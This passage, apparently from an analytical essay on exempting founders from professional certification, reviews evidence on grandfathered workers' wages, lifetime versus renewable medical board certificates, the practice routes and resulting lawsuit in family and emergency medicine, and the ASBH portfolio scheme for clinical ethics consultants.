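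Exempt holders may have their most lasting influence by writing the next set of rules. Suppose the board in the first example recruits its directors from people who have held the certificate for at least ten years. In year ten, nobody who passed the examination has held it that long, so every eligible director is exempt. These directors then decide whether exempt holders should have to sit the examination, and few of them are likely to favor it.

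Some of the commission's governance rules could weaken this hold, although it did not write them with founders in mind. The commission requires a certification board to have at least one voting member who represents the public, and it recommends rotating the other members. The 2021 draft also added long-serving board members to its examples of undue influence. The commission suggested including some newly certified people on the panels that write questions and set cut scores.

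The commission also requires the board to include certified people. This favours the founders at first, because before the first examination the only certified people are those the programme has exempted. A new board that wants examined holders to have a say in its first decade has to reserve seats for them and keep the experience requirement low enough for them to qualify.

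## Whether exempted practitioners earn more or perform worse

The dilution formula takes the quality of exempt practitioners as an input, which has to be estimated separately. Economists have estimated what practitioners earn after a licensing law exempts them, and medical researchers have measured how patients fare with doctors who never have to renew their certificates. Neither group set out to study founders, so their results apply only partly here.

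### Who gains when a state starts licensing

When a US state begins to license an occupation, it often "grandfathers" people already in it, letting them keep working. Han and Kleiner (2021), in *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering on Wage Determination*, studied a 75-year period and fifteen occupations that every state now licenses. They found that licensing raised the wages of grandfathered workers by almost 5 per cent.

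The usual explanation is that a licensing law makes newcomers pay for courses and examinations, so fewer of them enter, and customers compete for the practitioners who are left. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, estimates that licensing reduces the supply of labour by 17 to 27 per cent on average. Customers may also pay more because they see the licence as a sign of quality. An exempt practitioner can charge the higher price without having paid for the courses.

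Incumbents can then press for entry requirements that they will never have to meet. American accountants raised the university study needed for their licence from four years to five in the 1990s. Han and Kleiner (2017) recount the classic case, medicine, in an earlier version of their study, *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering on Labor Market Outcomes*. After the Flexner Report, a review of American medical schools, the profession made medical training longer and harder to get into, while doctors already in practice carried on as before. By the late 1930s, according to the economists Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets, doctors' earnings had risen 17 per cent more than those of dentists, whose requirements had changed little. Tighter entry may not explain the whole gap, because patients may also have come to value doctors more in those years.

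### How Han and Kleiner identify grandfathered workers

Han and Kleiner use US census data from 1940 onwards and a large government survey for recent years. Neither source follows the same person through a career, so they estimate how long each worker has been in the occupation, apparently from age and schooling, and check whether the state began licensing the occupation during that time. If a state began licensing occupational therapists five years ago, a therapist with ten years' experience counts as grandfathered and one with four years' counts as a new entrant.

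Because states licensed the same occupation in different years, Han and Kleiner can compare wage changes where a licensing law took effect with those of workers whom no licensing law covered. They adjust for education, experience, sex, race and marital status. In the 2017 version, grandfathered workers earned about 4 per cent more than workers in occupations that no state licensed. They earned 3.5 per cent more than people in the same occupations before licensing, but that difference was only marginally significant. In a later draft, Han and Kleiner (2018) estimate the gain at between 4 and 6 per cent.

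The wage estimate has been steadier than other parts of the study. In the 2017 version, about 10 per cent of workers in the licensed occupations counted as grandfathered, compared with only about 3 per cent in the 2018 draft. Much of the drop is probably because Han and Kleiner had collected better dates for the licensing of teachers, who make up 35 per cent of the licensed workers. The 2017 version also showed grandfathered workers working 13 to 47 extra hours a year, but this result disappeared in the 2018 draft. The 2018 draft also no longer had clear evidence that licensing shrinks an occupation, which weakens support for the usual explanation of why incumbents gain.

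The method also puts some people in the wrong group. A man who switched from insurance to teaching at 45, in a state that began licensing teachers when he was 40, has enough years of working life behind him to count as grandfathered, although he entered under the new rules. A more serious problem for studying exemptions is that Han and Kleiner cannot tell who needed one. A nurse who already met the new standard counts as grandfathered, and so does a colleague who fell far short of it. The 5 per cent is therefore an estimate of the gain from being in the occupation early, whether or not a person used the waiver.

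Han and Kleiner can't fully rule out other explanations for the gain either. A state might license an occupation just as its members were becoming better organised and better paid. They check for this and report that wages were fairly flat before licensing began, which makes that explanation less likely. People leaving the occupation are harder to account for. In the 2017 version, the premium is close to zero for workers grandfathered 11 to 20 years earlier and more than 30 per cent for those grandfathered 41 to 50 years earlier. The sample stops at age 65, so anyone in the second group started very young and stayed for a whole career. Their premium may be larger because weaker practitioners had left.

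In Han and Kleiner's 2018 draft, new entrants earned 8.2 per cent more than grandfathered workers. Given the new entrants' greater education and other measured advantages, Han and Kleiner would have expected a gap of 10.8 per cent. They treat the 2.6-point difference as a possible benefit of exemption, but it could equally reflect skills learned at work that the census does not record.

Founders of a field with a voluntary credential should probably expect to gain less than 5 per cent. Han and Kleiner cite survey evidence that certification affects wages less than licensing does. They also found that licensing lowered architects' wages, and suggest that one reason is that architects' earnings depend largely on reputations that cross state lines. The same is probably true of a well-known founder, since clients who hire her for her name have little reason to pay extra for the certificate.

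### Certificates for life in internal medicine

Higher pay is no guide to whether exempt practitioners do worse work. The best evidence on that comes from internal medicine, the general medical care of adults. According to Peri and Eisenberg (2025), in *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) began offering voluntary recertification in 1969, and fewer than 10 per cent of eligible physicians took it up. In 1990 the board stopped issuing lifetime certificates. New ones ran for ten years, and holders had to complete a programme called Maintenance of Certification (MOC) to keep them. Internists who had certified earlier received a renewal waiver and kept their certificates for life. (Family practice, by contrast, had made everyone renew from the start.)

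This gave researchers a natural experiment. Internists who certified in 1989 and in 1991 had learned much the same medicine and passed much the same kind of examination, but only the 1991 group had to renew. If researchers instead compared doctors who chose to renew with those who chose not to, they might just be measuring conscientiousness.

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2014), in *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement*, used the change in this way to compare 956 general internists who certified in 1991 with 974 who certified in 1989. They studied 84,215 patients of the first group and 69,830 of the second, all of whom were on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, and were treated by these doctors in 2001. For each group of patients, they counted hospital admissions that better outpatient care might have prevented and added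 up the cost of care, both before the first renewals fell due (1999–2000) and afterwards (2002–2005).

| Yearly figures | Doctors who had to renew | Exempt doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable admissions per 1,000 patients, before | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Preventable admissions per 1,000 patients, after | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Cost per patient, before | $5,157 | $5,133 |
| Cost per patient, after | $7,633 | $7,793 |

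Admissions rose steeply in both groups, presumably because the patients were getting older. The adjusted difference in growth was 0.1 admissions per 1,000 patients, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.9. This null result is fairly precise, since the interval extends only about 3 per cent of the later admission rate in either direction. Costs grew by $167 less per patient per year among the doctors who had to renew (interval $63.50 to $270.50), which is 2.5 per cent of the average cost.

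Gray worked for the board, according to the medical news outlet MDedge. If anything, this makes the null result on admissions more credible, since the board would have preferred a different result. In an interview, *Physician Maintenance of Certification Linked to Decreased Health Care Costs* (2014), he said the results neither supported nor ruled out an effect on quality, and that researchers should look at other measures.

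Gray and colleagues tested the effect of having to renew, but some doctors who had to renew did not. Lipner, Bylsma and colleagues (2006), in *Who Is Maintaining Certification in Internal Medicine—and Why?*, report that 23 per cent of general internists let their certificates lapse. If the same share lapsed here, and renewal helped only those who completed it, the measured effect would be about three-quarters of the effect of completing renewal. The measured effect was close to zero, so correcting for this would change it little. A more important limit is that the exempt doctors were only 12 years past their examination in 2001, so we can learn little from the comparison about doctors 30 years past theirs.

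Hayes, Jackson and colleagues (2014), in *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, looked at longer careers. They used a year of data, from 2012–2013, on 105 internists at four medical centres that the US Department of Veterans Affairs runs for former military personnel. Thirty-four held lifetime certificates and 71 held certificates that expire, and together they cared for 68,213 patients. The study found no significant difference between the two groups on any of ten measures, including cancer screening, control of blood pressure and blood sugar, and the drugs patients took after a heart attack.

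The odds ratios all lay between 0.95 and 1.1, where 1 means no difference, but some were much more precise than others. For bowel cancer screening the interval ran from 0.89 to 1.01, which is consistent with only a small difference. For beta-blockers after a heart attack it ran from 0.57 to 1.9, so one group's patients could have had nearly twice the odds of getting the drug without the study detecting it.

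Hayes and colleagues also adjusted for years since certification. But the lifetime holders had nearly all certified before 1990 and the others after it, so the adjustment relies on an assumption about how performance changes with time.

The setting may also have narrowed the gap. In an interview, *ABIM MOC and Recertification May Have No Impact On Patient Quality Care*, Hayes explains that the veterans' health system regularly sends its primary care doctors reports on their own performance. Such outside pressure can have large effects. In *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013) cite a study of US hospitals after their accreditor introduced standard performance measures in 2002. Over eight quarters, the share of heart attack patients who received aspirin on admission rose from 78 to 93 per cent. When an employer monitors its staff this closely,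 a renewal rule may be less necessary and exemptions from it may do less harm.

### Replies and later studies

Critics of compulsory renewal welcomed both papers. In a comment published by the National Board of Physicians and Surgeons, a rival certifier, Dr Teirstein wrote that Hayes and colleagues had completely supported the view that renewal has no effect on the quality of care. That claim is too strong for a study of 105 doctors with some very wide confidence intervals. The board also credits Gray and colleagues with finding no difference in "any clinical outcomes", although preventable admissions were the only clinical outcome they measured.

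The board's own researchers later found a difference in its favour. ABIM (2018) reported in a press release that women aged 65 and over were 2.8 per cent more likely to have annual breast cancer screening if their internist had certified after the renewal rule began. ABIM suggested that renewal may save lives every year, but the difference it reported is small and is in screening, not deaths.

Peri and Eisenberg cite a meta-analysis of 33 studies of the renewal programme, of which 16 showed a positive association with outcomes, 14 showed none and three showed a negative one. They consider the studies too poor in quality to support firm conclusions. They find "no tangible evidence" that lifetime holders provide worse care than doctors who renew. That is a fair reading, though most of the direct evidence still comes from the two 2014 studies.

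Some research that might seem relevant leaves out lifetime holders. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status*, for example, compares 1,260 internists who certified in 1991 by whether they had kept their certification twenty years later.

The programme has also changed since the patients in these studies saw their doctors. Rottman, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, describe how the American specialty boards are replacing a test every six to ten years with much more frequent assessment. The new format may work better, but the 2014 studies can't show whether it does.

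### Rule-makers with lifetime certificates

Peri and Eisenberg estimate that the renewal rule costs younger specialists an average of about $23,000 over ten years, and younger subspecialists about $40,000. Hayes pointed out in his interview that the board could list a doctor who had passed its examination 11 years earlier as "not certified" while one who had passed 25 years earlier was still certified.

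The board's main argument for renewal is that doctors forget what they learned, which makes the exemption harder to defend. In Healio's *'That criticism was justified'* (2024), the board's president, Furman McDonald, cites Hermann Ebbinghaus, who began documenting how people forget more than a century ago. Buscemi and colleagues cite a study in which internists did worse on a board-style test the longer they had been out of training. But the board exempts the doctors who have been out of training longest. Younger doctors can ask why they have to renew if exempt doctors give good care without doing so, and patients can question the exemption if that care isn't good. The board's best defence is that it promised these doctors a certificate for life.

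Buscemi and colleagues quote the certifying board's prediction that older internists would volunteer to renew as renewal became the norm, but report that fewer than 1 per cent of lifetime certificate holders did. Remakus (2026), who received his lifetime certificate in 1983, has never taken part in the renewal programme, though he says in *The controversy over Maintenance of Certification for grandfathered physicians* that he has done more continuing education than his state licence requires.

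People resent the exemption most when the exempt doctors make the rules. In July 2009, Buscemi and colleagues checked how many leaders of internal medicine with lifetime certificates had chosen to renew them. Three of 17 on the task force that had worked on the original renewal policy had renewed in general internal medicine, as had six of 30 on the board.

The low percentages that Fisher and Schloss use against the designers of the renewal rules match the totals for all the bodies that Buscemi and colleagues checked, which include the editors of a medical journal and the governors of a professional college. The board's own members did much better in their subspecialties, where 13 of 17 had renewed. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore rather unfair for the subspecialties, though it is fair for general medicine.

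ABIM now requires the physicians in its governance and on the task forces that write its questions to take part in the renewal programme, and presents this as setting an example. The rule was in force by early 2015, when a member of its internal medicine specialty board wrote about it on KevinMD (2015), a site for commentary by physicians. The member had certified in 1988 and could otherwise have ignored the programme.

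This policy addresses the complaint that rule-makers escape their own rules, and a new board could easily copy it, but other lifetime holders remain exempt. It may also exclude the programme's strongest critics from helping to govern the board, since physicians who refuse on principle to renew are ineligible.

### Founders who never took an examination

Everyone in the studies by Gray and Hayes had passed the board's examination at the start of a career, so these studies are evidence about renewal waivers. A finding that doctors do no worse for skipping a later test is weak evidence about founders whose first examination was waived, because those founders have never shown a board what they know.

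Studies comparing certified and uncertified doctors come closer to testing whether exempted practitioners perform worse. Buscemi and colleagues describe one, covering 40,684 hospital admissions for heart attack, in which certified doctors' patients had 15 per cent lower mortality. In another, with 101,251 Medicare patients, certified doctors were more likely to give the recommended drugs, but their patients died at the same rate. But uncertified doctors are a poor stand-in for founders. Some will have failed the examination and others could have taken it but didn't, whereas a founder may be uncertified because she was busy creating the field.

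There is some evidence that examinations detect differences in performance that colleagues' evaluations miss. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) reports a study that compared the scores of nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors with the results of half a million hospital stays. Higher scores were associated with fewer deaths and readmissions, but the evaluations doctors received during their training were not. This should worry a board that plans to exempt founders because their peers think well of them. However, the result may not apply to founders, because a supervisor's rating of a trainee contains much less information than thirty years of published work.

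Nobody seems to have compared founders who passed an examination with founders of the same field who never took it, on the same outcomes. One obstacle is sample size. If 80 per cent of exempt founders and 95 per cent of examined ones met the standard, as in the earlier example, a study would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If 90 per cent of the exempt founders met the standard, it would need more than 430 in each group, which is more founders than most young fields have.

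Selection would also be a problem, because a board tends to exempt its most eminent people and examine the rest. If the exempt group did better, their eminence might be the reason. The board could get a clearer answer by asking exempt founders to sit the examination privately, with no consequences for their status. Reviewers who don't know the scores could then judge recent cases from both groups. The board would have to do this in its first few years, before many of the founders retire.

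## Making founders sit the examination in family and emergency medicine

The American Board of Family Practice decided in 1969 to certify nobody without an examination, and the American Board of Emergency Medicine (ABEM) did the same a decade later. For a limited time, both let experienced doctors sit the examination without the formal training. Neither board therefore has exempt founders to compare with examined ones.

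### How general practitioners got a board

American general practitioners lost ground to specialists after the Second World War. Young's *A Brief History of the American Board of Family Practice* reports that specialists charged higher fees, few students wanted to go into general practice, and medical schools were dropping general practitioners from their teaching staff. Young was running the board at the time he wrote, and his account plainly favors it. The AAFP Foundation's *Timeline of Events Leading Up to the Creation of the American Board* (2019) records that in 1941 the American Medical Association (AMA) had rejected a resolution to certify general practitioners.

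In 1962 and 1963 Charles McArthur, a doctor from Olympia, Washington, tried to persuade the American Academy of General Practice, the general practitioners' national association, that it needed a certifying board. The academy polled its state chapters and got no clear answer. Another supporter, Thomas Rardin of Ohio, predicted that some family doctors would have little or no graduate training while others would have trained in approved programmes. Both men opposed grandfathering and wanted a board to certify only doctors with graduate training.

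That training was a residency, a period of supervised hospital work after medical school. In 1969 the AMA accredited just 15 residencies in family practice, so few of the academy's members could have completed one. McArthur and Rardin's rule would have shut out most of the doctors the new specialty was supposed to represent.

Nicholas Pisacano, who became the board's first executive director, wanted doctors to be re-examined. In 1964 he wrote that the general practitioner was "all but extinct" and called for periodic recertification, which the academy did not welcome. Amos Johnson, one of its leaders, warned the academy that it would "wither on the vine" if it did not support a board.

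The committee that approved new specialty boards rejected the founders' application in 1968. One reason was that the application did not adequately define which practising doctors could qualify by experience, so the plan must already have included a practice route. The committee approved a revised application in February 1969.

The academy then proposed its own "fellowship examination" for experienced doctors, which Young regards as an obvious attempt to pre-empt the new board. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), the umbrella organisation for specialty boards, strongly advised the academy not to certify doctors itself. Without that advice, general practitioners might have had two competing credentials in the first year.

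### Two routes to the same examination

The new board admitted both residency graduates and experienced practitioners to its examination. It promised to have "no grandfathers" (Puffer, 2020, *The American Board of Family Medicine*). Unlike McArthur and Rardin, it meant by this that every family doctor had to pass the examination, with or without a residency.

Every certificate also expired after seven years. To renew it, a doctor had to hold a full medical licence, complete 300 hours of continuing education, receive a satisfactory review of office records and pass another examination. Chapters of the academy pressed the board to drop compulsory re-examination, but the board refused.

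According to the AAFP Foundation's *A Timeline of Important Events in the History of the American Board*, about 4,000 doctors applied for the first examination, which the board held on 28 February and 1 March 1970, but the board accepted only 2,000. Puffer describes the first examination as having two sittings, in 1970 and 1971, so some of the remaining applicants may have had to wait for the second.

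Renate Justin, who was already in practice, sat the examination in 1970 and passed. In *The Recertification Exam* (Justin, 2015), she describes about twenty doctors in a freezing classroom with no pencil sharpener. The windows had no blinds, so the candidates could hardly see the projected pathology slides and worked from the proctor's description of what they were supposed to see. Justin had assumed when she left medical school that she was done with tests, but she decided that passing might give her some peace of mind and failing would make her study harder.

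The evidence that the board tested its own founders is much weaker than the evidence that it tested experienced practitioners. Under the rule, any founder who held the certificate must have passed the examination, but neither Young nor Puffer says whether Pisacano or John Walsh, the board's first president, ever applied for certification. Both men could have run the board without it.

### Why general practitioners accepted it

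The practice route gave the board a large membership before the residencies could supply one. About 22,000 doctors held the certificate by 1978, according to UMass Medical School's *History of Family Medicine Residency*. *Characteristics and practice patterns of…* (1980), a survey of residency graduates, found only 4,295 certificate holders in the United States who had finished a family practice residency between 1970 and 1978. Roughly four in five holders must therefore have qualified through practice.

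This generosity was defensible because everyone took the same examination, even though residency graduates could complain that older colleagues had skipped the training.

Compulsory renewal then prevented the first certificate holders from becoming a privileged group as they aged. Internists who certified in the same years kept their certificates for life, but a family doctor who passed in 1970 had to pass again. In 1976 the board approved 1,472 doctors to take its first re-examination, which gave it a second chance to identify anyone who should have failed the first test.

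The board also had to consider criticism from the American College of Physicians, which represented internists. The College argued that the new specialty was unnecessary and that its teachers would be inferior to those in established fields. Excusing the board's own members from the examination would have given the College an easy argument.

The number of certificates suggests that doctors wanted the credential, but it does not show that patients got better care. General practitioners who expected to fail could skip the examination and keep practising, which probably made the rule easier to accept.

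### Emergency medicine's practice route

American hospitals once staffed their emergency rooms with anyone from interns to dermatologists, according to the American Board of Emergency Medicine's *History*. By the early 1970s, career emergency doctors were drafting certification standards. They incorporated the board in 1976 and arranged for Michigan State University to develop the examination, as the board's first executive director recalls in ACEP Now's *The Long Road to the Recognition of Emergency Medicine*.

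ABMS rejected emergency physicians' first application but approved a second in September 1979, according to ABEM (2025). Under the revised plan, older boards such as internal medicine and surgery sponsored ABEM and had members among its directors until 2005. Emergency physicians therefore did not have sole authority over their own certification.

ABEM gave its first examinations in 1980. Only thirty emergency medicine residencies had existed in 1976, so it too opened a practice route. Melanson, Sexton and Heller (1996), in *Use of Practice Tracks in the Medical Specialties*, list the requirements:

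- at least 60 months of practising or teaching emergency medicine
- at least 7,000 hours of that work in total
- 2,800 of those hours within some period of 24 consecutive months
- 50 hours of continuing education for each full year of practice after 1973

Seven thousand hours over 60 months and 2,800 hours over 24 months both average about 27 hours a week. A doctor who worked one emergency shift a week for twenty years could reach 7,000 hours but would fail the 24-month test. ABEM could also credit up to two years of residency in another specialty towards the 60 months.

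These requirements only got a doctor into the examination, which had written and oral parts. Candidates sat the written part 16,170 times up to the end of 1988 and passed 9,887 times, or 61 per cent, as calculated from ABEM's *Application and Examination Activity* (2025). The pass rate for the oral part was 69 per cent.

ABEM's figures for those years do not separate the two routes, but plaintiffs who later sued the board alleged that 7,000 of its first 8,000 certified doctors had qualified through practice. Their total is plausible, since ABEM recorded 8,332 passes in the oral part by the end of 1989. If their split is also roughly right, most candidates were experienced emergency doctors and many of them failed, so ABEM was not certifying them as a courtesy.

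ABEM announced from the start that the practice route would last eight years after the first examination, and it closed the route on 30 June 1988. Applications rose from 1,977 in 1987 to 2,915 in 1988, then fell to 886 in 1989. Doctors who had met the requirements by the deadline could still apply until 1990, according to Melanson and colleagues.

The practice-trained share then shrank as residency graduates joined. According to ABEM's *2018-2019 Annual Report* (2019), 92.5 per cent of its 38,052 certified physicians were residency-trained. The remaining 2,850 or so had passed the same initial examination as everyone else.

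### The doctors who missed the deadline

Gregory Daniel, an emergency doctor in Buffalo, applied in 1988, before the route closed. He had apparently worked the 7,000 hours, but in less than five years, so ABEM turned him down. By the time he had completed 60 months, only residency graduates could apply. Raggi (2005) describes his case in the appeal court's opinion in *Daniel v. American Board of Emergency Medicine*.

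The practice route was open for eight years, but it required 60 months of emergency work. A doctor with no credit from another residency therefore had to start by the end of June 1983, five years before the route closed, to qualify.

Daniel sued ABEM in 1990. His first complaint objected, among other things, to having to send a photograph with his application, but he soon turned to antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain competition. In 1994 another 175 doctors joined him, and they asked to represent a class of about 14,000. They also sued 28 hospitals and the association of residency directors.

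The plaintiffs alleged that these organisations had kept the practice route closed to create a shortage of certified doctors and push up their pay. They estimated their losses at an average of at least $50,000 a year. They said that emergency departments had refused to hire them, or had dismissed or demoted them. They also complained that the public would wrongly think them less capable than certified colleagues, and that it was impractical for a working doctor to return to residency. They alleged that the hospitals also gained, because residents were cheap staff.

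ABEM had made one exception after 1988. Until June 1995, it let certain internists at teaching hospitals take the examination without a second residency. The plaintiffs treated this as part of the conspiracy. The exception made the residency requirement look less absolute than ABEM's refusals suggested.

The trial court dismissed the case without deciding whether ABEM had broken the law. In *Daniel v. American Bd. of Emergency Medicine*, Arcara (2003) held that the plaintiffs lacked antitrust standing, the right to bring this kind of claim. Antitrust law exists to protect consumers from high prices, and these doctors wanted a credential that would let them charge more.

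The appeal court upheld the dismissal in October 2005. It found that the case was in the wrong district and that the trial court had no jurisdiction over the hospitals or the residency directors. It declined to transfer the case because it agreed that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Raggi reasoned that they wanted to join the alleged cartel rather than break it up, since they had asked the court to reopen the practice route for themselves and leave the other restrictions in place. GruntDoc, a medical blog, quotes a statement that the decision effectively ended the 15-year suit.

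One of the three appeal judges, Katzmann, disagreed about standing. In his view, more certified doctors could mean lower prices for hospitals and patients, so the plaintiffs' interests were compatible with the public's. He thought ABEM might still win at trial, for example by showing that practice-trained doctors were less skilled. No court ever heard evidence on that, so the case does not support the idea that the excluded doctors were worse. Raggi did note that the plaintiffs had failed to show that 1988 was too early to close the route, given eight years' notice, but the case is still only weak support for the idea that closing a practice route is lawful.

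### The rival certificate

Daniel and some of the other plaintiffs obtained alternative certificates in emergency medicine. Raggi says the American Academy of Emergency Medicine issued Daniel's. The American Board of Physician Specialties (ABPS) also certifies emergency doctors outside ABEM's system, and it is not clear whether Raggi confused the two.

ABPS examines its candidates with a written test of 325 questions over six and a half hours, according to its *Emergency Medicine Examination Description*. It also accepts a shorter training path than a full residency. *One Year Fellowships Leading to Board Certification in Emergency Medicine* describes this path as 12 to 24 months of supervised work.

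Holders of an alternative certificate did not gain equal standing with those certified by ABEM. Daniel worked as an attending physician in a Buffalo emergency department, but the plaintiffs complained that other certificates brought less prestige and lower pay. When psychoanalysts excluded Jacques Lacan, he could take hundreds of followers with him. The excluded emergency doctors were numerous but mostly unknown, and the best-known people in their field presumably already held ABEM's certificate or could get it. A rival is much less of a threat to a board that admits its founders before closing entry to others.

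### Window length, notice and training places

| | Family practice | Emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| First examination | 1970 | 1980 |
| Practice route closed | 1978 or 1980 | 1988 |
| Residencies near the start | 15 (1969) | 30 (1976) |
| Training places near the close | 2,200 first-year places (1978) | 367 doctors starting (1988) |
| Renewal | Every seven years | Every ten years |

Sources disagree on when the route closed in family practice. The AAFP Foundation gives 31 December 1980, while Melanson and colleagues, who surveyed the boards by telephone in the mid-1990s and confirmed the answers by letter, give 1978. The foundation's date seems more reliable because it is exact and comes from a chronology that draws on the board's archives. If it is right, the route stayed open for nearly eleven years after the first examination.

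Neither window was unusual. Of the 24 specialty boards that Melanson and colleagues surveyed, 14 had once had a practice route, eight said they never had, and two were unsure. Routes that closed after a fixed period had lasted a median of 7.5 years, ranging from three years in surgery to 27 in neurosurgery. No board reported reopening a closed route. The finding that ABEM had behaved normally was convenient for Melanson and colleagues, who worked at an emergency medicine residency and published while the Daniel suit was under way, but the pattern is still clear enough.

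ABEM gave ample notice and was still in court for 15 years. Young and Puffer mention no comparable suit over family practice, though as the board's own historians they might have left one out. One likely reason for the difference is that general practice was an old and shrinking occupation. Most of its doctors already had plenty of experience when the board opened, while emergency medicine was still attracting newcomers who learned on the job. In a growing field, any closing date excludes many people partway to qualifying.

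Training places were also scarcer in emergency medicine. Family practice had 219 residencies by 1975, and in 1978 more than 2,600 American medical graduates applied for its 2,200 first-year places, according to *Graduate education in family practice* (1979). In emergency medicine, only 367 doctors started a residency in 1988, by the defendants' own figures. At that rate, training everyone in the plaintiffs' proposed class would have taken 38 years, even if they had filled every place. By 1999 the residencies were producing 1,039 graduates a year, enough to supply the specialty, but this did little to help doctors who had already worked in emergency rooms for ten years and had mortgages to pay.

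A board can close the route by date of graduation instead. In 1996 the preventive medicine board still considered experience from doctors who had graduated from medical school before 1984, but not from later graduates. This rule lets people already working in the field finish accumulating their hours, and newcomers know they need the residency. But the board has to keep judging individual work histories for decades.

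### Whether examinations favour recent graduates

A doctor who has just finished residency has recently studied the whole syllabus, while an experienced one may not have studied half of it for years. If an examination mostly measures that difference, it is a poor way to judge founders.

No pass rates by route to certification seem to have been published for family practice's early examinations, but *Performances of family practice diplomates on successive mandatory recertification examinations* (1993) compared scores at renewal. It followed 711 doctors who had qualified through practice in 1971–1973 and 1,233 residency graduates who had certified in 1977–1979. The residency graduates scored higher, and scores fell significantly at each re-examination.

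The practice-qualified doctors scored lower, but they had also certified about six years earlier, so the gap could reflect age or generation as well as training. The study included only doctors who had passed and renewed each time. Leaving out those who failed or gave up may make the gap look smaller than it was.

ABEM's figures from 1995 show a much wider gap. Of the residency-trained candidates taking the written examination for the first time, 88 per cent passed. Subtracting them from the totals leaves 496 other attempts, only 21 per cent of which passed. But these include attempts by residency graduates who had already failed once and by any remaining candidates from the practice route and the internists' exception, so the gap is not a fair measure of the value of experience.

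On the oral examination, 97 per cent of the first-time residency candidates passed, compared with 66 per cent of the others. This gap was narrower than on the written part, but that could be solely because only candidates who had passed the written part took the oral, so the results don't show that experienced doctors do better when they can talk through a case.

The 1993 study offers another explanation for falling scores. A family doctor's practice may narrow over the years, while half of the examination covers the full breadth of the specialty, so her scores could fall each time even as she gets better at the work she does. The same could happen to a founder who knows more than anyone about one part of a field and has neglected the rest. But a certificate in family practice attests to competence across the whole specialty, and a patient may have a condition from the part the doctor has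 neglected.

ABEM has since built its examination even more around recent graduates, and from 1995 it used first-time candidates from residencies as the reference group for the written paper. That is sensible once nearly everyone enters through a residency, but a younger board that did the same would be measuring its founders against their own students.

At renewal, the family practice board gave doctors an examination and also reviewed their office records to see how they had managed acute and chronic conditions from a list it supplied. Remembering the textbook well helps little in that review.

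## Judging ethics consultants by their record

A clinical ethics consultant advises patients, families and hospital staff on ethical conflicts in care, such as whether to withdraw a ventilator from someone who will not recover. American consultants tried to build a credential around evidence of past work, which they proposed to review at the start. The family practice board had reviewed doctors' office records only when the doctors renewed a certificate they had earned by examination.

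### Practitioners before standards

In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a coma, to have her ventilator withdrawn, and gave a hospital ethics committee a part in the decision. In Relias Media's *ASBH to Address Lack of National Standard for Ethics Consultation*, Joseph Fins, a physician who heads medical ethics at Weill Cornell Medical College, traces the authority of such committees to that case. In the early 1990s the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, began requiring them to have some way of handling ethical disputes, but let them decide who would do it.

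Ethics consultants came from medicine, nursing, law, philosophy, theology and social work. Carol Bayley, who oversaw ethics at a group of forty hospitals, describes their varied preparation in a collection of comments by ethicists in Catholic health care that opens with Repenshek (2014), *Quality Attestation for Clinical Ethics Consultants*. Some had sat on an ethics committee for years and kept being asked to help at the bedside. Others had taken a degree with supervised practice. Bayley thought the degree might give people the right vocabulary, but she wasn't sure it made them better consultants.

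Early proposals about qualifications tended to reflect the proposer's background. In 1991 the physicians John La Puma and David Schiedermayer argued that a consultant needed clinical experience as well as knowledge of ethics, a standard many philosophers in the field would have struggled to meet.

The field's first national standard came in 1998. According to Hartman, Widdershoven and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizing and Fostering the Quality of CES Through a Dutch National Network*, 21 scholars held six three-day meetings over two years and invited comments on a draft. Their report, *Core Competencies for Health Care Ethics Consultation*, set out the knowledge and skills that consultants needed. The scholars offered these as voluntary guidance and declined to recommend certification. They feared that certified consultants would displace patients and doctors as decision-makers, and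 that certification would drive some disciplines out of the field. They also doubted that anyone could test the skills reliably.

The worry about disciplines was partly that a certificate would exclude some of the field's founders. Requiring clinical training would have excluded philosophers, and requiring a philosophy degree would have excluded most nurses and doctors.

By 2010 the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the main professional society, was planning certification after all. Its president, Mark Kuczewski, said in *ASBH goes forward with CEC certification* (Medical Ethics Advisor, 2010) that certification was coming whoever ran it, and that for-profit companies were interested. He thought ASBH should do it because "we are the people where the expertise resides", but that the certifying body would eventually need some independence from the society so that it didn't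 simply protect the members' interests. Both points are sensible, but a small field will struggle to act on both because the experts it needs are the society's members.

One of the society's committees had just recommended that it address "grandparenting of expert clinical ethics consultants if certification becomes a mandate". So the society was considering an exemption for senior consultants, but only if certification became compulsory and they could lose their work without it.

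### The portfolio and the oral examination

Fins became president of the ASBH and appointed a task force, which he led with Eric Kodish, a physician at the Cleveland Clinic. The task force published its plan as Kodish, Fins and colleagues (2013), *Quality Attestation for Clinical Ethics Consultants*, in the journal of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. The center's press release, *Improving the Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultants* (2013), lists twelve members. Seven had medical degrees, and the others included a lawyer, a nurse and a theologian. Kuczewski was a member, as was Stuart Youngner, who had helped lead the 1998 task force.

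The task force called its scheme "quality attestation". Kodish and another member, Martin Smith, had proposed a four-step certification process with two colleagues in 2010, and the new plan kept two of the steps, a portfolio and an oral examination. A candidate had to submit:

- a curriculum vitae and a summary of relevant education and training
- a statement of his or her philosophy of clinical ethics consultation
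- letters of evaluation
- full discussions of six cases in which the candidate had led or co-led the consultation and had written or co-written the notes
- one-page descriptions of six more cases

Each full discussion had to cover the story of the case, the ethical issues, the consultant's assessment and recommendation, and the outcome. Candidates whose portfolios passed would go on to the oral examination, which drew partly on what they had submitted.

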